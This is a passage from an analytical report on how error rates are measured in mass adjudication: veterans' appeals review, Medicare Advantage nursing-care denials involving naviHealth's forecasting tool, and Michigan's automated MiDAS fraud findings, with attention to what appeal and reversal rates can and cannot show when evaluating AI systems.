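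### A natural experiment

Because the Board picked drafts for review at random, researchers could test whether the review improved decisions. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the Board sent 5 to 10 per cent of drafts to its reviewers. One of the four researchers, David Ames, had headed the quality review office.

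Cases were selected for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases were comparable. If the review had removed the flaws that lead to remands, reviewed decisions should have had fewer appeals or remands than unreviewed ones. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on either. Their estimates were precise because they had some 30,000 to 60,000 reviewed cases, so the result is not explained by a lack of data.

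Reviewers who pass 94 per cent of drafts can improve at most the other 6 per cent. The Board's reviewers could have corrected more decisions by flagging more drafts, but each additional flag would have lowered the accuracy score that the Board reported to Congress. Ho and colleagues concluded from the Board's internal records that the review was probably ineffective by design, because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors.

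The experiment tested whether the review improved decisions and did not measure how many decisions were wrong. The review might have failed to reduce remands because the reviewers missed the flaws, judges ignored the memos, or the court remands cases for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the decisions.

Two further findings suggest that the reviewers missed or excused much of what the court objected to. First, Ho and his co-author David Marcus reported in the opinion article *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the reviewers identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate in the same decisions.

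The other finding is that when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court still remanded nearly three-quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Suppose that 94 per cent of the reviewed decisions that reached the court had passed, and that the court remanded 75 per cent of those. Even if it had also remanded every decision that the reviewers had flagged, the remand rate for all reviewed decisions that reached it would have been only 76.5 per cent. Knowing that a decision had passed would then have lowered its estimated chance of remand by only 1.5 percentage points, which would have given the veteran almost no help in predicting the outcome of an appeal.

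### Two rates with different denominators

The Board's quality rate and the rate at which the court finds errors have different denominators, so both could be correct. In *DAMA Chairman Luttrell During Oversight Hearing on Appealed Claims Decisions*, the chairman of the House subcommittee that oversees the Board raised the common objection, asking how the quality rate could be so high when the court kept catching the same mistakes.

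| Measure | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Board's reviewers find an error | 8.1% | Sampled drafts in the new appeals system, fiscal 2022 |
| Veteran appeals to the court | 8–9% | All Board decisions, fiscal 2024 |
| Court returns all or part of the case | Over 80% | Appealed decisions, fiscal 2019–2022 |
| Court returns all or part of the case | About 7% | All Board decisions, combining the two rows above |
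| Court reverses the Board | Under 0.4% | Appeals filed, by the Board's count |

The return rate comes from Curda's testimony, and Hennings was still relying on GAO's figure in May 2026. The court's rulings are compatible with any accuracy rate for the Board between about 2 and about 93 per cent. The higher figure, which is close to what the Board reports, applies if every returned decision had a real flaw and no other decision did. The lower figure applies if every decision that nobody appealed was flawed as well.

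In its reply to GAO, the Board pointed out that more than 92 per cent of its decisions are not appealed. But many of the veterans who did not appeal had won, and others had no right to appeal yet. According to Hennings, of the new-system appeals that the Board decided in fiscal 2025, it allowed 27 per cent outright, denied 20 per cent and remanded 29 per cent to VA for more work. Veterans cannot appeal a Board remand to the court. If every appeal came from an outright denial, and the 2024 appeal rate still held, veterans would be appealing more than 40 per cent of those denials.

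Selection into appeal could therefore explain the gap between the headline figures, but not why the reviewers and the court disagreed about the same decisions. They may have disagreed partly because a veteran's representative points the court to the allegedly defective passages, while the reviewers read a draft with nobody arguing against it.

The two bodies also apply different standards. The reviewers count a flaw as an error only if it is undebatable, whereas the court can remand a decision because the Board explained it inadequately. The law requires the Board to give reasons for its findings and conclusions. Curda reports that about three-quarters of the remand reasons in the Board's data concern inadequate explanation. The Board replies that no statute defines an adequate explanation, which gives the court broad discretion to send cases back.

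To reverse a decision outright, the court must conclude that the Board's findings were "clearly erroneous", which is a much stricter test. The Board counts one or two dozen reversals a year out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. An evaluator could report that the court faults over 80 per cent of appealed decisions or under 0.5 per cent, depending on whether the evaluator counts remands.

Most remands do not involve a judge. Almost every appeal goes through a mediation conference, and if the veteran's representative and VA's lawyers agree that the Board made an error, they file a joint motion that lists it. The clerk of the court then returns the case to the Board. The Board describes these motions as the subjective opinions of litigants and says they often have no bearing on the quality of its decision. Court officials told GAO that the parties to a joint motion generally acknowledge that VA made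 a factual or legal error, or that the case needs more information.

The officials' account is more persuasive, since VA's lawyers have no obvious reason to invent errors by their own department. The lawyers might still give up a defensible decision because redoing it would cost less than arguing about it, and that would look the same in the remand figures as a real concession of error.

The Board also had a reason to want a high score. It cited its accuracy rate in annual reports and congressional hearings, and SIEPR's article says that such measures affect its funding. Ames says that his attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors. He knew the programme from the inside, but he also has a stake in replacing it, because the reforms proposed in Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues' *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* draw on a pilot that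 he designed at the Board. VA's general counsel also questioned the reported rates in 2010 because remands were so common, and in 2017 about 100 staff attorneys told congressional committees in a statement that they had lost confidence in the Board. A similar conflict of interest can arise wherever a body grades its own decisions, as the UK Home Office does in asylum cases.

### What a remand leaves open

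In a hypothetical case, a veteran says his back condition began during his service. His own doctor agrees in a letter, but a VA examiner does not. The Board denies the claim and discusses only the examiner's opinion. The court cannot tell whether the Board found the doctor's letter weak or overlooked it, so it sends the case back.

The judge might then explain that the doctor never saw the service records and deny the claim again, in which case the first decision was badly written but its outcome was at least defensible. Or the judge might read the letter properly for the first time and grant the claim. The court's records contain the same remand in both cases. Even a later grant would not show whether the first denial was wrong if it relied on a new medical examination.

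According to Hennings, Ridgway and Ames found empirically that after a remand for inadequate reasoning, the Board often reaches the same outcome in a better-written decision. This supports the Board's view that a remand is not proof of a wrong outcome. It is weaker evidence that the original outcomes were right, since judges may be reluctant to change their minds. The Board now automatically returns remanded cases to the judge who signed the original decision. This may help judges learn from the court, but it makes the second decision a less independent check on the first.

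A developer might test an AI system for detecting faulty Board decisions on past appeals, labelling a decision faulty if the court sent it back. A system that flagged every decision would then be right about 80 per cent of the time. If the developer labelled only reversals as faulty, between one and four of every 1,000 appeals would count, and a system that flagged nothing would be right over 99 per cent of the time.

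Labels based on the court's rulings would also omit the error that the Board's own reviewers found most often in the new appeals system. Improper remands, in which the Board sent a case back to VA unnecessarily, made up 31 per cent of the errors they recorded in that system from fiscal 2020 to 2022. Veterans cannot appeal those remands, so the internal review is a better source than the court's rulings for checking whether an AI system makes the same error.

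The court's reviews of the Board's work are not fully consistent either. In its comments to GAO, the Board cited a 2016 article by Ridgway, Stichman and Riley, which found that the outcomes of the court's single-judge decisions varied enough to be a serious problem. The Board also said that some of its decisions followed the law at the time and became wrong only when the law changed. A developer who used remands of those decisions as labels would penalise a system for failing to predict later rulings.

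Remands are more useful for testing how well an AI system writes reasons. If the court returned a case because the Board ignored one of the veteran's arguments, an evaluator can check whether the system's draft for the same case addresses that argument. The evaluator would have to read the orders and motions, because the Board's coding of remand reasons is incomplete. Board staff use their judgement to choose the category that best fits each remand, and they recorded no reasons in fiscal 2020 or for half of fiscal 2022.

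To learn about outcomes, the evaluator would have to follow each remanded case to its new decision, record whether anyone had added evidence, and preferably have a different judge decide it. Even then, the sample would include only cases that veterans chose to appeal. Re-reviewing randomly selected cases avoids this limit.

### GAO's recommendations

GAO could not verify the Board's accuracy rates for two of the four years it examined, because the Board had lost the original error data. One official calculated the rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board also did not track whether judges corrected the errors that reviewers found, so it did not know how many flawed drafts it had sent to veterans unchanged.

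GAO made four recommendations, and its 2025 updates to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) list two as implemented. In December 2024 the Board adopted written procedures for storing the data and for calculating the rate, which it now calls a "quality assurance rate". It also began to record how judges respond to the reviewers' memos. Judges rejected 0.35 per cent of the feedback between October 2023 and April 2024, according to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*. So few rejections are unsurprising when reviewers raise only undebatable errors. The figure is also based on what the judges said they would do, not on a check of the decisions they issued.

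The other two recommendations were still open in March 2025. GAO wants the Board to study the underlying causes of its most common errors and remands, and the Board has hired a consultant to help. A House bill introduced in December 2025, the *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025*, would require the Board's annual report to identify the factors that contribute to remands.

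The Board rejected the remaining recommendation, to study how to evaluate the consistency of its judges' decisions. It argued that judges must be independent and that outcomes should vary with the facts of each case. GAO agreed that variation does not necessarily mean decisions are poor, but thought that large differences could reveal a judge who had misunderstood the law. The Social Security Administration has used "heat maps" of errors to see whether all its judges make a given mistake or only one does.

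Without a consistency study, anyone evaluating an AI system on the Board's cases has no baseline for how often the judges disagree with one another. They could not say whether a system that departed from the Board in 15 per cent of cases was unusually erratic or more consistent than the judges.

### Accuracy figures for automated claims

VA has expanded automation in first-level claims, which are decided before any appeal to the Board. Officials credit it with faster and more accurate processing, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. VA puts its claims-processing accuracy at 94.02 per cent, the highest 12-month rate in two years. That figure covers all claims, whether or not software helped to process them, so it does not show how accurate the automated work is. *VA Backlog Drops 57% but Accuracy Still Matters* (Ioannilli, 2026), published on a veterans' law firm's site,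 points out that the figure comes from VA's internal checks and not from an independent review.

One outside comparison is how often veterans succeed when they ask a more senior VA adjudicator to review their claim. The senior adjudicator decides afresh on the same file, so new evidence cannot explain a different result. Hennings reports that these reviews succeeded in 14.5 per cent of cases in fiscal 2019 and 24.2 per cent in fiscal 2025. He thinks the rise is consistent with reviewers becoming more willing to act on a difference of opinion. If he is right, the rate could have risen this much without any decline in the accuracy of the original decisions, and an evaluator who blamed the increase on automation would be mistaken.

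## Medicare Advantage denials of nursing care and the appeals that overturned them

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that contract with Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, and they enrol about half of its beneficiaries. The insurer that denies a request for care usually also decides the first appeal, whereas the Board of Veterans' Appeals is reviewed by a court outside its department. Insurers reverse most of the nursing-facility denials that patients appeal, and a lawsuit describes an alleged reversal rate of this kind as an algorithm's "90% error rate".

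Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Suppose an 82-year-old woman has surgery for a broken hip, and her hospital wants to move her to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. The hospital sends her insurer a request, and she waits there for the answer. Medicare covers the stay if, among other things, she needs skilled care every day and can "as a practical matter" get it only as an inpatient in such a facility. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) cites this rule and adds that a patient who could get the same therapy effectively at home does not qualify. If the woman lives alone up a flight of stairs, two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether she qualifies.

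### naviHealth and its forecasting tool

Some insurers hire contractors to review these requests. One contractor, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth and works for its plans and for other insurers. It reviews requests for admission to a nursing facility, and it reviews ongoing stays to decide whether the insurer should keep paying.

naviHealth has a program called nH Predict. According to the patients and families who are suing UnitedHealth, it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients, then forecasts how long the patient will need care and when she should go home. UnitedHealth Group calls it a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead. In the company's account, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists by its description of the job, may approve care but may not deny it. They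 refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who review each patient's clinical information and decide.

The plaintiffs allege that this review means little in practice. They say that naviHealth set a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1 per cent of the days the program projected, and that it disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the projections. UnitedHealth denies this. A physician can sign every denial and still be under pressure to match the projections. The parties dispute whether physicians use the projections as advice or are in effect bound by them, and no court has yet resolved the question.

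It is also unclear whether naviHealth used nH Predict for admission requests. The original complaint mostly described stays that ended too early. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) adds that the program recommends refusing admission when it forecasts that a patient needs no care after a hospital stay, which UnitedHealth also denies. Its memorandum confirms that naviHealth reviews both admissions, with 460 coordinators, and continuing stays, with 1,500, but naviHealth may not use the same software for both. In a parallel lawsuit against Humana, another large insurer, the company's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) likewise denies using nH Predict to make adverse coverage decisions.

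Appeals do not measure how many days off a forecast of a patient's length of stay was. If the insurer stops paying on the projected discharge date, many patients will leave then because they cannot afford to stay, so comparing that date with the actual discharge date will make a bad forecast look accurate. A fair test would need patients whose coverage did not depend on the forecast.

### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

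The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which the estates of two patients filed in a federal court in Minnesota, alleges in its first paragraph that UnitedHealth used an AI model it knew to have a 90 per cent error rate. The basis for that figure comes 37 paragraphs later, where the plaintiffs state, "upon information and belief" and without citing data, that over 90 per cent of denials are reversed, either in an internal appeal or before a federal administrative law judge. Lawyers use "upon information and belief" for something their clients believe but cannot yet prove from their own knowledge.

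The plaintiffs' 90 per cent figure must refer to *appealed* denials, because they also claim in the same document that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If patients contest 20 of every 10,000 denials, no more than 20 can be reversed. The insurance critic Potter (2026) also explains the figure as a share of appealed denials in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. At that rate, appeals would reverse 18 of the 10,000 denials and uphold two, and nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980. The share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

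The 0.2 per cent appeal rate is doubtful, because the plaintiffs took it from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. Potter repeats it, but also reports that patients appealed about 12 per cent of the prior authorization denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2023.

In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs add that over 80 per cent of prior authorization denials are reversed on appeal, citing a senator's statement at a 2023 hearing. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies that either figure describes the company's own decisions. The company says it cannot tell which denials the 90 per cent figure refers to, and that the figure appears to relate to data for the whole Medicare Advantage market.

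The plaintiffs also allege that when a patient's appeal reaches an administrative law judge, UnitedHealth deliberately does not contest it, and either defaults or agrees to pay, so that nobody can take the matter further. This allegation weakens the plaintiffs' own inference, because if it is true, a reversal at that stage means the company chose not to argue and doesn't show that anyone examined the patient's records and found the denial wrong.

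The patients' histories, as the plaintiffs describe them, do not fit the 90 per cent figure well. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing-facility care for about three weeks that July and then stopped, although his therapist's notes described weakness and limited movement. He lost his appeals, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. A measure that counts only reversed denials as errors would classify his denial as correct, even though it is at the centre of the lawsuit.

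Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, had a leg immobilised by pins and an external frame. An independent review organisation restored her coverage on 27 September 2023 but upheld a later denial on 10 October, when she still could not walk and was waiting for the operation to remove the frame. The two rulings covered different dates, so her need for daily skilled care may have changed, or the reviewers may have judged the same need differently. The lawyers chose these plaintiffs because they had been harmed, so their record on appeal, like the 90 per cent figure, does not come from a random sample.

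The lawsuit may never produce an error rate. In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims, leaving two about the contract between UnitedHealth and its members. According to both sides' *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), UnitedHealth told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the question is whether it kept that promise. Whether it wrongly denied care that Medicare covers is a separate question. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one theory of damages is that members overpaid for their insurance, which does not seem to require a ruling on whether any particular denial was right.

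The evidence exchanged in discovery could still be useful to an evaluator. UnitedHealth asked to limit discovery at first to whether the program had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, but a judge refused, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. *AI in Insurance Coverage Decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that in March 2026 the court allowed the plaintiffs to seek material, within limits, on the company's policies, its oversight of the tool and how staff used it. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The court had not certified the case as a class action when UnitedHealth filed its new answer on 4 September. The latest major filing listed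 on Georgetown Law's tracker is a scheduling order of 18 September.

### The inspector general's figures for June 2024

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published much better numbers in June 2026. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) reports on every request for admission to a skilled nursing facility that 19 insurers or their contractors processed in June 2024. The insurers, which insured 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage members, denied 12 per cent of the requests. Patients or their hospitals and doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95 per cent of the appealed denials.

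naviHealth processed half of all the requests and denied 14 per cent of them. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11 per cent, and other contractors 9 per cent. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers overturned 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent does not confirm the lawsuit's 90 per cent, because HHS OIG counted admission requests, while most of the lawsuit's patients lost coverage during a stay. Those patients appeal to an outside body instead of to the insurer. HHS OIG also grouped the denials by the company that issued them, and it is disputed whether nH Predict played any part in admission decisions. The 97 per cent therefore describes the outcome of appeals against naviHealth's denials and cannot be attributed to its software.

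Denial rates also varied greatly between insurers. *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), an article originally from MedPage Today, reports that one insurer denied 23 per cent of its 591 requests and another 0.4 per cent of its 242, a single denial. Unlike New York's asylum judges, insurers do not receive their cases at random, so some may cover healthier patients or deal with hospitals that ask for more. HHS OIG wrote that no particular denial rate is expected or correct.

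### How many of the denials were wrong?

According to the same article, the insurers received about 109,400 requests and denied about 13,500. Patients appealed 2,445 of the denials, and the insurers reversed 2,313 and upheld 132. About 11,055 denials therefore went unappealed.

Suppose, for now, that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right. If all the unappealed denials were also right, 2,313 of the 13,500 were wrong, or 17 per cent. If all of them were wrong, the total is 13,368, or 99 per cent. More generally, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and reviewers reverse a share *v* of those:

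Lowest share of wrong denials = *a* × *v*

Highest share of wrong denials = *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*)

The width of the range is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. The reversal rate moves the range up or down but does not narrow it. Even if the insurers had overturned every appealed denial, the range would still have been 82 points wide.

An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones. This is plausible if patients and hospitals mostly appeal when they have a strong case, but less so if the sickest patients, or those with no family to help, are the ones who do not appeal. Under this assumption, the highest possible share of wrong denials is *v*. For nursing facilities, that only lowers the top of the range from 99 to 95 per cent.

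The assumption helps more with two costlier kinds of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the same insurers and month, and reports that the insurers overturned 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs over a long period, and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy. Patients appealed about a third of these denials, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive.

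| | Skilled nursing facilities | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | About a third | About a third |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Possible share of denials that were wrong | 17–99% | 14–81% | 12–79% |
| The same, if unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones | 17–95% | 14–43% | 12–36% |
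| Lowest possible number of wrong denials per 100 requests | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Nursing-facility denials had by far the highest reversal rate on appeal. But patients appealed a smaller share of them, so the minimum share of denials that were wrong was similar for nursing facilities, hospitals and rehabilitation. Insurers denied hospital and rehabilitation requests so often that the minimum number of wrong denials per 100 requests was about four times as high as for nursing facilities. A developer who used reversal rates to find the area most in need of correction could choose the wrong one.

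Like other appeal figures, these ranges leave out wrongful approvals, and the insurers approved about 95,900 nursing-facility requests that month.

### When a reviewer reverses nearly everything

UnitedHealth received about 1,027 of the nursing-facility appeals, or 42 per cent, and reversed its denial in all but about three of them (99.7 per cent). The other 18 insurers together reversed about 91 per cent of the denials appealed to them, though Healthcare Dive attributes the high overall rate largely to UnitedHealth.

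UnitedHealth's reviewers may have looked carefully at each case and found that nearly every appealed denial was wrong, or they may approve almost anyone who appeals. The reversal rate would be 99.7 per cent either way. If 100 of the 1,027 denials had been correct, the reviewers must have reversed at least 97 of those, since they upheld only about three denials in all. A reversal is evidence that a denial was wrong only if the reviewers reverse wrong denials more often than correct ones, and an evaluator cannot tell from the rate alone whether they did.

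An insurer might approve an appeal for reasons unrelated to its merits. Contesting an appeal takes a physician's time, and most patients never file one, so the insurer may spend little by approving everyone who does. Darlene Buckner, another of the plaintiffs, had a triple bypass in November 2023, and UnitedHealth refused her admission to a rehabilitation or nursing facility. The plaintiffs say a hospital case worker appealed on 16 November and UnitedHealth had approved a nursing facility by the next day. An approval that fast could be a routine concession, but a physician could also have seen an obvious mistake in ten minutes.

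UnitedHealth's appeal decisions would also make very poor test data for an AI system meant to detect wrongful denials. A month of decisions includes only about three denials that a reviewer considered sound, which is too few to show whether the system recognises correct denials.

In long-term care hospital and rehabilitation cases, reviewers upheld more than half of the appealed denials, so their decisions could be more informative than if they had approved every appeal. But a reviewer who reversed 36 per cent of denials at random would produce the same statistic. The differences between insurers also give some reason to doubt how informative the decisions are. For rehabilitation facilities, Humana overturned 14 per cent of appealed denials and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan 86 per cent. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, overturned 10 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals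 but over 80 per cent for rehabilitation, according to figures from MedPage Today and from *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, published by Becker's. Humana's rehabilitation denials may have been much sounder than the Michigan insurer's, or its reviewers much harder to persuade. Because each insurer judges its own denials, it could lower its published reversal rate by rejecting more appeals.

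### Reversals caused by new documents

So far every reversal has counted as an error. AHIP, the main trade association for health insurers, objects that many denials result from missing or incorrect paperwork. If a hospital forgets to send the physical therapist's assessment, for example, the insurer may deny the request and then approve it on appeal once the assessment arrives.

Such a denial is defensible on the original file, as the warehouse worker's was before her psychiatrist's report arrived, even if the patient qualified from the start. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI system applied the rules correctly should score its decision against the documents it had. An evaluator who wants to know how many eligible patients went without care, even for a few days, should count the denial and then check whether the system could have requested the missing page instead of refusing.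 Both measures are reasonable, but the appeal figures do not separate denials that misapplied the rules from those that were defensible on an incomplete file.

If half of the 2,313 reversals came from new documents, and those denials were right on the original files, the estimated share of nursing-facility denials that were wrong would shift from 17–99 per cent to 9–90 per cent. If all the reversals were of this kind, the lower end would be zero. Nobody has published the proportion of reversals that came from new documents.

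Missing paperwork is a less convincing explanation for the differences between insurers. A hospital that forgets to include the therapist's assessment presumably does so regardless of the insurer, so this doesn't easily explain why reversal rates for rehabilitation range from 14 to 86 per cent. Some insurers may be more likely than others to phone for a missing document before they refuse. If so, both paperwork and the insurers' own choices would account for some of the variation.

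The industry also objects that the figures are old. Mary Beth Donahue of the Better Medicare Alliance, which represents Medicare Advantage plans, said that insurers had dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations since 2024, including more than 15 per cent of those in Medicare Advantage. Fewer patients would have to wait for permission, but insurers are most likely to drop the requirement for treatments they nearly always approve. That would raise the denial rate among the remaining requests even if reviewers judged each one as before. AHIP also complains that the inspector general ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of care after hospital. This is an argument for having prior authorization, but it doesn't help establish how many denials were correct.

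According to Healthcare Dive, the investigators accepted that their data could not establish whether denials were inappropriate. HHS OIG still concluded that the very high reversal rate indicates some patients were initially denied medically necessary care. That conclusion is hard to dispute, because it would be false only if every one of the more than 2,300 reversals came from new evidence or a needless concession.

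### Figures for all kinds of care

In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, the health research organisation KFF compares the inspector general's denial rates with an overall rate of less than 8 per cent for all services. The overall rate includes many requests that insurers rarely refuse, so it can stay low even when insurers deny most requests for long-term care hospitals.

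KFF puts the share of appealed denials that insurers overturned at 80.7 per cent for 2024 and 67 per cent for 2025. An evaluator would have to check that both figures count the same appeals before concluding that first decisions improved or that appeals became harder to win. The 2024 figure comes from insurers' reports to Medicare and counts both partial and full reversals. For 2025, a federal rule required insurers to publish their own prior authorization figures for the first time. The rule leaves out drugs, and it requires insurers to report approvals after appeal only for standard requests, not for expedited ones. A rate compiled from those publications would miss many urgent cases, such as patients waiting in hospital for a nursing-facility bed, and could be well below the 2024 figure even if insurers made decisions the same way.

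Neither rate conflicts with the 95 per cent for nursing facilities, because a reversal rate for all services is an average weighted by how often patients appeal each type of care. The inspector general's figures for a single month range from 36 to 95 per cent across types of care. If patients appealed more long-term care hospital denials and fewer nursing-facility denials, the average would fall even if reviewers decided cases just as they do now.

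### Checking denials against the coverage rules

The inspector general had already used a better method in a report published in 2022. Investigators drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials, appealed or not, that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the case files, and physicians reviewed the medical records in some of them. They estimated that 13 per cent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

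The reviewers found two common causes. Some insurers applied clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said that a request lacked documents when the records already in the file were sufficient. The second finding partly answers AHIP's point about paperwork, because it shows that insurers' claims of missing documents are not always correct.

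The 13 per cent figure covers all kinds of care in 2019, so it may not hold for nursing facilities in 2024. If it did, 1,755 of the 13,500 denials would have been wrong, yet the insurers reversed 2,313. At least 558 reversals, about a quarter of the total, would then have undone denials that were correct under the rules and the original file. If instead every reversal corrected an error, wrong denials must have been more common among the 2024 nursing-facility requests than in the 2019 sample. Only a new review of the files could show which is closer to the truth.

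The investigators' 13 per cent includes some reviewer noise, because two reviewers can disagree about whether a patient could "as a practical matter" manage at home. HHS OIG plans to examine a sample of case files from requests for post-hospital care, which could give a comparable estimate for the denials discussed here.

*UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth's latest audit found minor problems in how the company develops its medical policies, the written criteria that inform approvals and denials. The audit did not evaluate how staff apply those criteria, so it does not provide an error rate for denials. Even when the criteria match Medicare's rules, a reviewer or a program can misapply them to a patient with a broken hip.

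Since January 2026, a federal pilot called WISeR has brought prior authorization to certain services in traditional Medicare in six states. Private companies use AI to help screen the requests, and clinicians are responsible for refusals. In Texas, the approval rate reportedly rose from 62 to 84 per cent after physician review. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians approved 58 per cent of those that the first screening had not (22 of every 38).

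Patients would not have had to appeal to get that review, so selection into appeal would not distort the result. Michigan went further and re-examined a whole caseload of automated fraud findings. In Texas, though, a physician may have approved a request because of documents that arrived after the screening, and such an approval would not show that the software had misread the file. The two percentages also do not show whether anyone checked the 62 per cent of requests that passed at the first attempt, which would include any wrongful approvals by the software.

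## Michigan's second look at automated unemployment fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency produced or initiated tens of thousands of findings that people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The agency later re-reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70 per cent of them. Nobody had done a similar check on the unappealed denials in the June 2024 Medicare data.

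### How MiDAS found fraud

In December 2020, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had said when they claimed benefits. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they had not. If no answer arrived in time, the agency's "logic trees", the rules built into the software, required a finding that the claimant had lied on purpose. Some answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

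The claimant then owed the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the state could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

Some of the discrepancies came from averaging. According to an earlier district court ruling, the system spread a claimant's quarterly income evenly across every week of the quarter. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, is laid off, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight. Spread over thirteen weeks, her income is $500 a week, so she appears to have concealed $500 in each of those eight weeks. Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency billed her $24,530, including $18,824 in penalties.

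According to the district court's 2021 summary judgment ruling, the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. In November 2015, the US Department of Labor formally determined that making these findings automatically had violated federal regulations.

### The 93 per cent and the 85 per cent

News reports usually give MiDAS an error rate of 93 per cent. That figure describes the first batch of the re-review, which the agency completed in November 2016. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) attributes it to the agency, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count, 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases. In the 2021 ruling, the figure appears only as an allegation by the plaintiffs.

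The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the state's final, lower figure for automated findings and confirms the 44 per cent often quoted for findings with human involvement.

| Stage of the re-review | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, automated findings, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
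| Interim count, findings with staff involvement, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final count, findings resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final count, findings referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final count, both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

The overall rate uses the total of 43,928 reversals in SBAM's *UIA To Refund $20.8M After Nearly 70% Fraud Cases Overturned*. If the whole first batch belongs to the 40,195 computer-resolved findings, reviewers reversed only about 74 per cent of the other 17,768. The first batch was therefore a poor guide to the rest. It contained more than 22,000 cases, but they were not a random sample.

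The agency's own staff reviewed the findings, working with the Department of Labor on the first batch. They asked whether each claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether she had attempted fraud.

### What a reversal meant

According to the Talent Investment Agency, most of the people whose findings were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. MiDAS had correctly identified these overpayments but wrongly accused the recipients of fraud and penalised them. An evaluator should score overpayment and fraud findings separately, because a system could detect overpayments well and still be useless at detecting fraud.

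The reviewers also had information that was unknown or not considered when the original findings were made. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons for the 6,872 reversals in the interim count. In 72 per cent, the original finding relied on averaging wages, which the Department of Labor later disallowed. In 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and got new information, and in 7.5 per cent it used information that had arrived after the decision. Only 5 per cent were reversed because there had been no overpayment. Hearing officials had returned the remaining 0.5 per cent for reconsideration.

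These reasons allow very different error rates for the same 14,454 findings:

| Which reversals count as errors | Share of findings |
|---|---|
| All of them | 47.5% |
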